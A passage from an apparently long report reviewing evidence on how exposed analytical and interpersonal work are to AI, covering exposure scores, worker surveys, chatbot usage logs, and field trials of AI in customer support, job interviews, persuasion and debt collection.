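The way exposure was measured also makes analytical skills more likely to predict it. Analysts at Pew Research Center used their own judgement to rate O*NET's 41 general work activities as having high, medium or low exposure. The table shows how many activities received each rating, both among those that O*NET groups as mental processes and among those that involve communicating with, managing or advising others.

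| Kind of activity | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental processes, such as analysing data | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Dealing with others, such as coaching | 1 | 8 | 5 |

Five of the nine activities with low exposure involve dealing with people: building relationships, caring for others, resolving conflicts, building teams and coaching. The other four are physical or repair work. The analysts rated coaching low because most of the detailed tasks under it involve personal interaction. Much of the difference in exposure between analytical and social jobs therefore comes from the analysts' view of what AI could do in 2023.

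Like the sorting prompt, their ratings separate customer service from coaching and negotiation, so not all work with people scored low. They hesitated over "performing for or working directly with the public", but rated it high after looking at its 14 detailed tasks, because most involved customer questions and complaints or creating music. Only a few, such as dancing and auditioning, seemed hard for AI.

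Pew Research Center calculated each job's exposure score by dividing the average importance rating of its high-exposure activities by the sum of the averages for its high-, medium- and low-exposure activities. Mechanical drafters average 3.28, 2.88 and 2.16, so their score is 3.28 ÷ 8.32, or 0.39. The top quarter of occupations count as most exposed. Because the score is relative, a job can drop out of that quarter if coaching and conflict resolution become more important to it, even if data analysis remains as important as before.

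The survey of skills and the regression can therefore both be right:

- The regression compares occupations that are equal on the other skills, while Pew's shares count each skill family without adjusting for the rest.
- The regression has separate coefficients for science, mathematics and programming. The analytical family averages them together with five other skills, which hides the negative coefficient on science.
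- The regression covers the whole range of exposure and counts every occupation equally, whereas the shares cover only the most exposed jobs and count workers.
- The regression uses ratings of how much time AI could save, while Pew's shares depend on its analysts' ratings of broad work activities.

Reading, writing, listening and speaking all have positive coefficients, and all four belong to the fundamental family, which has the highest share in the most exposed jobs. Neither result suggests that talking to people is enough to keep a job's exposure low.

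### Surveys of what workers do

Nearly all these scores assume that a job contains the same tasks wherever people do it. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) tested this assumption in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a working paper from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO). They used surveys that ask workers what they do. Their analytical measure combines how often people read various materials and how often they face problems that take at least 30 minutes to solve. Their interpersonal measure covers sharing information, selling, persuading, negotiating, teaching, advising and planning other people's activities.

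They compared the answers with an ILO exposure index built from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations, so the results don't depend on O*NET. In the seven countries with the most detailed data, both analytical and interpersonal tasks were most common in moderately exposed jobs, and the pattern was stronger for interpersonal tasks. The most exposed jobs were mainly clerical or highly digitised, such as insurance agent. People in these jobs often followed set procedures, both when analysing something and when dealing with customers.

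This supports the finding from the US totals that routine thinking work has the highest exposure. It also shows that correlations in this area can miss a clear relationship. If interpersonal work becomes more common as exposure rises to a middling level and then becomes less common, a straight line through the data could be almost flat.

### Why the scores fit poorer countries badly

Under the ILO index, about 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed, compared with about 15% in low-income countries, because poorer countries have fewer office jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues also found that, within the same broad occupations, workers in poorer countries do fewer analytical tasks and more manual tasks than workers in richer countries.

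Suppose an occupation in the United States is 50% analytical, 30% interpersonal and 20% manual, and the same occupation in a poorer country is 30% analytical, 20% interpersonal and 50% manual. With the average scores calculated above for δ = ½, the American job scores 0.36 and the other 0.24. A researcher who applied the US score to both countries would overstate exposure in the poorer one by half. The ILO's index has the same problem, although it is based on Polish tasks rather than the American ones most other indexes use.

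Gmyrek and colleagues tried to correct for this in 46 countries by predicting exposure from a job's computer use, routine manual tasks, analytical tasks and interpersonal tasks. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. The adjusted scores followed national income much more closely than the original ones.

Some of the evidence on analytical tasks is indirect. For 31 middle- and high-income countries, the researchers used answers from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. The other 15 countries, mostly poorer, took part in a World Bank survey of urban workers, which had different questions and many missing answers. For those countries, the researchers estimated how much of each kind of task people did from how much they used computers at work, assuming the relationship was the same as in the OECD survey. They cite earlier checks in which such estimates agreed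 closely with workers' direct answers.

If people in Ghana use computers less, this method will estimate that they do less analytical and interpersonal work. A market trader who negotiates all day without a computer, for example, would get a low interpersonal score. The method can't show whether one kind of work is reduced more than the other. The results are good evidence that exposure scores from rich countries are too high for poorer ones, but they are little help in judging whether the gap between analytical and interpersonal work is larger or smaller in poorer countries.

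Lower exposure is only part of the difference, because internet access also varies. Nearly all shop sales assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. Both groups sell to customers and have the same score on the ILO index, but hardly any of those in Guinea-Bissau could use an online AI tool in their work.

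## Where people actually use AI

Many workers use AI for interpersonal tasks, some of them at rates close to those for data analysis. Use is low in jobs that consist of looking after people or serving them in person. It is also low among receptionists and bank tellers, even though their work is scored as fairly easy for AI. Most of this evidence comes from a survey. Results from records of chatbot conversations differ, partly because the records show what someone typed but not which part of the job it was for.

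### Asking workers about their ten main tasks

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked nearly 14,000 US workers about their tasks in four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each respondent typed in a job title, which the researchers matched to an official occupation. Respondents then saw the ten O*NET work activities that matter most in that occupation and ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI at work also ticked the activities it regularly helped them with, which gives an adoption rate for each task.

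If 200 survey respondents negotiate contracts and 60 of them use AI for it, the usage rate for that task is 30%, however often those 60 use it. Chat logs can't provide this figure because they contain no information about people who don't use AI.

The rates are fairly stable between waves. Across tasks, the November 2025 rates correlate at 0.73 to 0.76 with those from the other three waves. But the survey covers only a job's ten main tasks, so it misses things like the occasional negotiation, and people may not notice AI that is built into other software. The survey also leaves out AI that works without an employee, such as a company chatbot that answers a customer by itself.

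By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues call its use "widespread but shallow". Over 40% of tasks have an adoption rate above 20%, but fewer than 3% have a rate above 50%, and none exceeds 70%.

### Analytical and interpersonal tasks in the survey

The tasks with the highest adoption are mostly analytical, such as reading documents for technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%) and analysing data to find trends (57.5%). The ten tasks with the lowest adoption all have a rate of zero. Some are physical, such as driving trucks, and others involve people directly, such as presenting menus to customers or collecting biological specimens from patients. These zeros are imprecise because a task needed only 20 respondents to be included, and zero users out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

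Bick and colleagues conclude that adoption is lowest in manual tasks and those that require direct interaction with people or equipment. The tasks at the bottom of the list fit that description, but other interpersonal tasks have high adoption. The table sorts some of the paper's tasks by this report's definitions.

| Analytical task | Adoption | Interpersonal task | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse data to identify trends | 57.5% | Collaborate with others on design specifications | 54.8% |
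| Investigate organisational or operational problems | 49.7% | Resolve personnel or operational problems | 40.3% |
| Evaluate project feasibility | 49.8% | Direct organisational operations | 33.5% |
| Estimate project or operating costs | 10.7% | Help others get access to services | 12.3% |
| Check documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% | Notify others of emergencies or problems | 6.9% |

In these figures, both kinds of task range from under 10% to over 50%. The paper's tables mostly list extreme cases, so the figures can't show how far apart the two averages are.

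A chart in the paper's appendix groups the tasks into 37 broader activities and appears to list them by adoption within each group. Of the 15 activities that involve other people, resolving conflicts and negotiating comes first, followed by guiding subordinates and maintaining relationships. Selling is fourth, working directly with the public is tenth, and coaching and caring for others come last. By contrast, analysts at Pew Research Center in 2023 rated conflict resolution and relationship-building as low in exposure and working with the public as high.

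One likely reason is that people in different jobs do these tasks. Managers often negotiate, while shop and restaurant staff often work with the public. Adoption is about 80% among chief executives, personal financial advisors and public relations specialists, who all deal with people a lot. It is 30% among customer service representatives, 11% among fast food and counter workers and 8% among receptionists.

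The specific task someone is doing explains about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Their occupation is slightly more informative. Grouping tasks into analytical and interpersonal loses detail, so it must explain less than the specific task does. Also knowing which individual is doing the task raises the share explained to 44%, and age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase.

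Bick and colleagues suggest that people learn to use AI for one task and then try it on others. A worker whose use of AI for other tasks is 10 percentage points higher is about 5 to 7 points more likely to use it for a given task, according to estimates designed to remove the effect of personal enthusiasm for AI. The evidence is weaker within detailed occupations, where workers' tasks are so similar that the method can barely estimate the effect. This kind of learning would help explain why adoption is high for negotiation, since a manager who already uses AI to write reports has less to learn before using it to prepare for a difficult meeting.

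### How well exposure scores predict use

The survey can also be used to test the exposure scores. The table shows the share of variation in adoption (R²) that each score explains. Eloundou and colleagues' scores appear at three values of δ, the credit given to tasks that need additional software.

| Score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, δ = 0 | 5% | 7% |
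| Eloundou and colleagues, δ = ½ | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, δ = 1 | 50% | 44% |
| Felten and colleagues' abilities index | 53% | – |
| Webb's patent measure | 23% | – |
| A 2018 machine-learning score | 0.6% | – |

Bick and colleagues report that exposure scores explain 5% to 53% of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, excluding the 2018 score. Even the best scores leave about half of the variation unexplained, though some of that is sampling error. In an occupation with 20 respondents and a true adoption rate of 40%, the estimated rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

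Felten's index best predicts AI use across occupations, even though it includes no social abilities. This could be mainly because it separates office jobs from physical ones, so the result doesn't rule out a smaller effect of social ability.

Eloundou and colleagues' scores predict use far better at δ = 1 than at δ = 0. Perhaps chatbots can now do much of what raters in 2023 thought would need additional software. But a high δ makes the scores more sensitive to the difference between thinking and manual work, which could also explain the result.

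Bick and colleagues regressed adoption on the δ = 1 scores and compared each occupation's actual adoption rate with its predicted rate to find where the predictions fail.

| Occupation | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 17% | 61% |
| Bank tellers | 18% | 52% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
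| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% |
| Chief executives | 80% | 52% |

People in the first four occupations do routine or clerical work, often while dealing with the public, and use AI much less than predicted. The teachers and executives use it much more, although their interpersonal work is harder to script. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a St. Louis Fed column summarising the paper of the same title, points out that jobs like special education teaching also involve planning, communicating and gathering information. On this evidence, the most scripted interpersonal jobs have high exposure but fairly low adoption.

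These are the largest misses among hundreds of occupations, so chance has probably exaggerated some of them. In the same list, adoption is 61% among construction equipment operators and 49% among laundry workers, which is hard to believe.

### What the user wants and what the chatbot does

A conversation with a chatbot involves two activities, the user's and the chatbot's. If a user asks how to use a new photocopier, the user is trying to operate office equipment, while the chatbot is training someone to use it. Studies of chat logs can reach opposite conclusions about interpersonal work depending on which activity they count.

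In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label both the user's goal and the AI's action in 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2024. The two sets of labels did not overlap at all in 40% of conversations. Users mostly wanted to learn something, communicate, explain or write. The AI mostly provided information, explained, taught and assisted. In an earlier version of the paper, coaching others was 10.6 times as common among AI actions as among user goals, and training others in operational procedures was 17.9 times as common.

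Counting the AI's actions makes chatbots look very active in interpersonal work because nearly any helpful answer qualifies as assisting or informing someone, whatever the question was. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that providing "general assistance" means something different for a passenger attendant than for Copilot.

The Copilot study also measured how well conversations went, using user ratings and a model's assessment of whether Copilot had completed the task. Conversations went best for communicating, teaching and writing, and worst for data analysis and image generation. The split between analytical and interpersonal work would suggest the opposite order. The data analysis result is probably out of date, though, since over half of the workers who analyse data for trends now use AI for it.

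Two results from the earlier version are less favourable to AI in interpersonal work. Users were less satisfied when Copilot tried to encourage them or advise them on products than when it helped them encourage or advise someone else. Conversations about conferring with clients or coordinating with others also tended to cover only a small part of that work.

Tomlinson and colleagues turned these results into an "AI applicability" score for each occupation:

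score = sum over activities of (importance to the job × completion rate × share of chats in which AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity)

The score includes only activities that make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. In the earlier version, sales had the highest average score of 22 occupational groups (0.32), just ahead of computer and mathematical work (0.30), and healthcare support had the lowest (0.05). The score for sales reflects Copilot's success at giving people information and doesn't depend on whether salespeople use Copilot.

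*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched each of a million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to the single O*NET task that fitted it best. This method mainly captures what the user was doing. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37% of the conversations, far more than their share of jobs. Interpersonal tasks appeared when they involved information or planning. Among physical therapists' tasks, people used Claude for patient education but not for hands-on treatment. Among marketing managers' tasks, they used it for market research and strategy but not for coordinating trade shows.

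Handa and colleagues also recorded which occupational skills Claude displayed in its replies. Active listening was the second most common, while negotiation was rare. The researchers attribute the high rank of active listening to Claude rephrasing what users write and asking clarifying questions, so it doesn't mean that users were looking for someone to listen to them.

Chatterji and colleagues classified single ChatGPT messages in 2025, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Like the Claude study, theirs mainly covers the user's task. Bick and colleagues analysed a later release of these data and found that editing written material made up 15% of use. The only other category with at least 7% was preparing informational or instructional materials. Both involve communicating, but neither label shows whether the user was teaching a class, advising a client or selling something.

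### Why the sources disagree

Bick and colleagues compared the three sets of chat logs with their survey. They divided AI use in each source among the same 332 work activities, classifying Copilot use by the user's goal. The table shows the largest activity in each source, as a percentage of all AI use in that source.

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
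| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| Look up information, on paper or online | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 |
| Direct organisational operations | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The correlations between pairs of sources range from 0.08 (Claude and Copilot) to 0.38 (ChatGPT and Claude). The survey's correlations with the chat logs are 0.34 for Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Copilot.

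These figures overstate the disagreement because a few very large categories dominate them. A single activity accounts for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and each set of logs. Comparing the activities by rank instead of size raises the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.69. The sources therefore agree moderately well on which activities involve more AI use, but not on how much more.

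Some of the disagreement is to be expected, since a share of chats is not an adoption rate. It depends on three things:

share of chats ∝ workers who do the task × adoption rate × chats per user

Suppose 400 workers negotiate and 100 write code. If 20% of the negotiators use AI and have two chats each, they produce 160 chats. If 60% of the coders use it and have 20 chats each, they produce 1,200. Coding then accounts for 7.5 times as many chats as negotiation, although its adoption rate is only three times as high.

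The platforms also attract different users, and their logs include conversations unrelated to work. A question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone planning dinner.

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to how the chats are labelled. An O*NET task usually combines an activity with a purpose, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. A classifier can identify the activity from the text but usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it tends to assign a generic label. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations where O*NET lists editing as a separate activity. Many more people edit, but O*NET includes it in their other tasks.

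### How editing can hide interpersonal work

Labelling errors matter for this comparison when they move a chat from one kind of work to the other. If a professor asks for help with data and the classifier labels the chat "analyse data" instead of "research topics in area of expertise", it still counts as analytical. But if a manager asks AI to improve written feedback for an employee, the classifier may label the chat "edit written materials", so that managing someone is counted as work on text.

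An invented set of ten chats shows how large the effect could be.

| Chats | Label by activity | Label by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Four improve a technical report | Editing | Analytical |
| Three improve feedback for an employee | Editing | Interpersonal |
| One improves a pitch to a client | Editing | Interpersonal |
| Two rehearse a negotiation | Interpersonal | Interpersonal |

By activity, two of the ten chats are interpersonal. By purpose, six are.

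Chat logs may undercount the use of AI in management. About 43% of US workers are in occupations that include directing organisational operations, and a third of the survey respondents who do this use AI for it. Directing operations is the largest single category of AI use in the survey, yet it is almost absent from all three sets of chat logs. Managers presumably use chatbots, but their conversations probably appear under writing, analysis or searching for information.

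The survey, by contrast, can overstate AI's role. A manager who uses AI only to improve the wording of feedback may tick the whole task of coaching, even though they still have to talk to the employee. The survey is better at showing which interpersonal tasks involve AI, but it can't show how much of each task AI does.

### How Anthropic's measure filters out use

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined Claude's usage data with the 2023 exposure scores to produce a measure they call observed exposure. Mouchel and colleagues write out its formula for a single task, which in words is

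observed exposure = enough work use (1 or 0) × rated feasible in 2023 (1 or 0) × automation factor

A task has enough use if it appears at least 100 times in work-related data (about 0.0025% of traffic). It counts as feasible if its 2023 score at δ = ½ was at least 0.5, which excludes every task in E0, the unexposed class. The automation factor is 1 if Claude does the task for people and ½ if it only helps them, with mixed use in between. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by estimated working time.

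The example below applies the formula to an invented counselling job.

| Task | Share of time | Uses | 2023 score | Automation factor | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write case notes | 30% | 5,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer written enquiries | 20% | 400 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Counsel clients | 40% | 20,000 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Negotiate fees | 10% | 60 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The job scores (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 1.0), or 0.38. Counselling adds nothing because the feasibility filter excludes it, although it has more use than the other three tasks combined. Without the filter, the job would score 0.74. Fee negotiation scores zero because it has fewer than 100 uses. That threshold isn't adjusted for how many people do a task, so it can exclude tasks from small occupations even when most of the workers use Claude for them.

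The measure can show that people don't use Claude for tasks the 2023 scores rated as exposed, but it misses any use for tasks rated as unexposed (E0) because it filters them out. This limits any comparison of interpersonal and analytical work, because the filter removes much more interpersonal work. In Bouquet and Sheffi's totals, E0 contains 33% of interpersonal thinking work and 82% of in-person care, but only 16% of analytical work. Even if Claude fully automated every task, analytical work could score no higher than 0.84 on those totals and interpersonal thinking work no higher than 0.67. The filter alone would therefore create a gap of 0.16 (calculated before rounding), even with no difference in use.

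Anthropic reports that only 3% of Claude use falls on tasks with a 2023 score of zero, which suggests that the filter discards little use overall. That 3% could still include a good deal of the use for particular interpersonal tasks, because much of the total is coding. The labelling problem also affects the 3% figure. If the manager's feedback is labelled as editing, it counts as use of a task that the 2023 scores rated as feasible, and the interpersonal task it served appears unused.

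Despite the filter, customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation, between computer programmers (75%) and data entry keyers (67%). In the survey, only 30% of them reported using AI at work. Both figures could be right. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the high rank to the growing number of customer service tasks in traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. If such a system answers a customer by itself, Anthropic's measure gives that use full weight, but no representative would report it in a survey.

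## Which features of interpersonal work keep AI out

Interpersonal tasks can involve a conversation, physical presence, a lasting relationship, responsibility for the outcome and a client who wants a human. Some of these features limit what AI can do, and better technology can remove those limits. Others limit what clients, employers or workers will accept, which may not change however good the technology gets.

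| Feature | Example | Does it limit ability? | Does it limit acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Interviewing a job applicant | Not much, at least with strangers | For some people |
| Physical presence | Bathing a patient | Yes | Possibly |
| Lasting relationship | Seeing the same clients for years | Mostly untested | Probably |
| Responsibility | Deciding whom to hire | Not by itself | Yes |
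| Wish for a human | Confiding in a therapist | No | Yes, but price may outweigh it |

### AI that assists customer support agents

The best-known workplace study of AI in conversation, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 support agents as a large software company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, but the agents could edit or ignore them and remained responsible for the conversation.

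Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled agents and close to zero for the most skilled, whose conversations got slightly worse. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

Some of the improvement was in how people treated each other. Customers wrote more politely and asked for a supervisor less often, and the less skilled agents began to write more like the skilled ones. This weakens Deming's argument that social skills resist automation because people can't put them into words. A language model can learn from transcripts of good agents at work, even if nobody has spelled out what those agents do.

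*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave some of its chat agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. These agents worked faster and got better ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as other agents' customers did. The AI therefore improved customers' experience of the service without measurably improving how well their problems were solved, which is the opposite of what one would expect if dealing with people were the part of the job AI couldn't help with.

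The top fifth of agents got worse on both measures, apparently because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once. The trial also covers only the harder cases, because Alibaba's customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a human only if it fails. Neither study shows how well AI would have done these agents' jobs alone.

### AI that replaces the interviewer

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested replacing human recruiters with an AI voice agent in interviews for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Working with a recruitment firm, they randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, the AI, or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants what it was, then followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, with room for follow-up questions. A human recruiter still decided whether to make an offer, after reviewing the interview and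 a test score.

The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a firm that assigned job applicants to either an AI or a human interviewer. The firm received 70,884 applications, and the main comparison covers 53,660 of them. It made offers to 9.73% of applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a 12% increase, or about one more offer per hundred applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on interview quality, offers and retention.

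One weakness is that recruiters reviewed the AI's interviews alongside their own, and they may have judged their own more harshly. But if they had only been more lenient toward the AI's interviews, they should have let in weaker candidates. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel also find no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They credit the AI's consistency, since its interviews varied less than those of many different recruiters and drew out more relevant information.

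Most applicants accepted the AI interviewer, and 78% of those who could choose picked it. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. Applicants found the AI less natural than a human interviewer but rated the overall experience about the same, and fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3% compared with 6.0%).

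However, this setting favoured AI. The interviews followed a guide, and the applicants had good reason to cooperate because they wanted something from the firm.

### AI that replaces the persuader

Persuasion is a harder test, because the other person has no particular reason to agree. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI moved it.

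| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

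AI won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across groups, persuasion closely followed the number of checkable claims per conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate. Supplying such claims is closer to an analyst's work than to building rapport. But humans who said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

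AI also did better when people were asked to give up money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic.

But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. All the conversations were between strangers and in writing, and writing may have put canvassers who are used to talking at a disadvantage. Experienced salespeople and negotiators might also do better than the people in these experiments.

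### What written tests of social skills leave out

One recent benchmark appears to contradict these trials. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, gave four language models 263 written exercises covering all 35 O\*NET skills and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Mathematics (73.2) and programming (71.8) scored highest. Active listening scored lowest (42.2), and social perceptiveness scored 51.5.

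The scoring method explains much of this. A program gave answers points for completeness, depth and signs of reasoning, using features such as length and keywords, without checking whether the answers were correct. It added credit for calculations in mathematics exercises and for working code in programming exercises. Hard exercises scored higher than easy ones (61.0 compared with 53.2), which Jadhav and Danve attribute to longer answers. A good listener might reply to an upset colleague with "That sounds exhausting. What happened?", which would earn few points for completeness or depth. Reading comprehension, one of language models' greatest strengths, came second to last.

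Even taken at face value, the benchmark scores differ little between social and analytical work. O\*NET's six social skills averaged 57.3, and complex problem solving scored 59.2. The four models tested, including LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also much weaker than the best models now available.

The main problem with written exercises is that they involve no other person, and better scoring wouldn't fix that. A negotiation exercise describes several parties and asks for a strategy. This tests planning, but a negotiator also has to notice when the other side is bluffing, respond to an unexpected offer and be believed when threatening to walk away. An exercise in social perceptiveness describes what someone did, although noticing it is often the difficult part. The interview and persuasion trials are much better evidence because they measured what happened to the people the AI interacted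 with.

### The OECD's expert ratings

The OECD has experts rate AI on nine separate scales, including language, social interaction and problem solving. Each scale has five levels, with the abilities that are hardest for AI at the top. It makes sense to rate language separately from social interaction, because a system can be fluent without understanding the person it is talking to. In an early example, the OECD tentatively judged that part of teachers' work with learners needs level 5 in social interaction.

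The OECD's 2026 exposure measure compares AI's capability levels with those each occupation requires. The smaller this capability gap, the higher the occupation's exposure. Community and social service jobs have the largest gap at 6.4, followed by legal and teaching jobs at 5.8, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks*. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance.

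This supports the view that analytical jobs are more exposed than caring ones, but it doesn't show that social interaction is the reason. The gap also covers physical abilities, and lawyers' work, which is heavily analytical, has the same gap as teaching. The underlying ratings also go out of date quickly. *From PISA to AI* reports that the scales' first ratings already needed updating for the systems of 2025, and that a revision was planned for early 2026.

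### Physical presence

Some in-person tasks, such as bathing a patient, need hands. A chatbot can't do these at all, which is the main reason in-person care and service tasks have such low exposure scores. Other tasks, such as counselling or a job interview, are usually done in person. If people can get the same service by phone or video, physical presence is a habit or a preference and doesn't limit what AI can do.

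*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* looks at tasks of the second kind, because it mainly covers work that people can do on a computer. The researchers had 202 workers rate 171 tasks on features such as whether a task "benefits significantly from in-person interaction", then used GPT-4o, a language model, to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. They compared 3,179 tasks with high exposure and 2,349 with lower exposure. The less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, in-person contact, relationship-building and social connection, while the more exposed ones involved more creativity, freedom and happiness. The social differences also appeared in the workers' own ratings, so GPT-4o didn't create them.

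However, the study is better evidence of what workers think is special about their jobs than of what AI can't do. Both of its measures are ratings, with the exposure ratings based on patents, and nobody tested AI on any of the tasks. The differences may also be small, since the study counted anything above 0.1 points on a five-point scale as meaningful. Job interviews and fundraising both require some sensitivity to other people, and AI did well at both when researchers tested it.

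### Lasting relationships

Almost all the trials involve people who meet once. The clearest evidence on longer relationships comes from *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Chinese consumer lender that used AI to phone people who had missed a payment. The AI did considerably worse than the human callers it replaced.

In a randomised part of the study, AI called half of the borrowers for the first five days and humans called the other half. Humans then took over every case. By day five, AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than humans had. The gap fell to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had started with AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

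Promises seem to be part of the explanation. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise an AI that they would pay than to promise a human caller, and those who did promise an AI were less likely to keep their word. This suggests that a promise to a machine feels less binding, because if only the most willing borrowers made promises to an AI, they should have kept them more often.

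The callers date from around 2021, so their poor conversational skills are weak evidence about current AI. They had shorter conversations than humans, and a clumsy caller may also get more half-hearted promises. But if people feel less obliged to a machine, a more fluent one won't solve the problem. This may matter for therapists, teachers and managers, whose work often depends on people doing what they promised. I think it is a plausible limit on AI that nobody has properly tested with recent systems.

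### Responsibility for the outcome

In both the support studies and the interview trial, a human made the final decision, so these studies can't show what happens when no human does. Responsibility differs from an ordinary ability. An AI can recommend a candidate as easily as it can interview one, but it can't lose its job or licence over a bad decision.

Being responsible also changed how people used the AI's work. Jabarian and Henkel found that recruiters gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test when the AI had interviewed the applicant. The recruiters seem to have trusted an interview less when they hadn't conducted it themselves.

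Workers want to keep control of this kind of work too. Shao and colleagues developed a five-level scale of human involvement, ranging from AI-driven tasks to human-driven ones. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* reports their 2025 finding that workers were comfortable leaving information tasks to AI but preferred to concentrate on interpersonal and organisational work themselves. Workers have an obvious interest in keeping the parts of a job they enjoy, though, and managers and software suppliers usually decide what to automate.

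Responsibility may also protect less work than it seems to. Suppose a recruiter spends 20 minutes interviewing each applicant and five minutes reviewing the interview. If AI does the interviews, the recruiter can remain responsible for five times as many applicants in the same time.

### The wish for a human

Some clients may want a person even when AI does the job equally well. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tested whether better and cheaper AI is enough to overcome resistance to automation (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). Most of the resistance came from doubts about whether AI could do the work, not from ethical objections (Berkman Klein Center, *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, 2026). Those doubts should fade if AI proves capable. But Riley warns that firms can put off customers and employees by automating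 work in which people value a "personal touch", even if AI is better at it (HBS Working Knowledge, *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*).

The same reaction appeared in a 2019 sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, which Choi and colleagues describe. AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they said at the start that they were machines. Their sales ability hadn't changed, so almost all of the fall must come from lower acceptance of AI. Yet the AI interviewer in the Philippines also identified itself, and only 5% of applicants refused to continue. People who want a job have more reason to stay on the line than people who receive a sales call.

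What people say they want can also change once they see the price. A client will choose a human only if

extra value of a human to the client > human's price − AI's price

If a client would pay up to $40 more per session for a human therapist than for an equally good AI, the client's choice depends on the prices. When the therapist charges $100 and the AI costs $20, the client will choose the AI. When insurance reduces the therapist's price to $30, the client will choose the therapist. The client prefers a human in both cases, so a survey that asks only about preference would get the same answer each time.

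Familiarity with AI may also affect whether people accept it. Applicants with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to choose the AI interviewer, and those attitudes could spread as more people use AI. But experience doesn't always increase acceptance, since the Chinese borrowers who had dealt with AI callers were less cooperative for months afterwards.

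## What has happened to jobs, pay and stock prices

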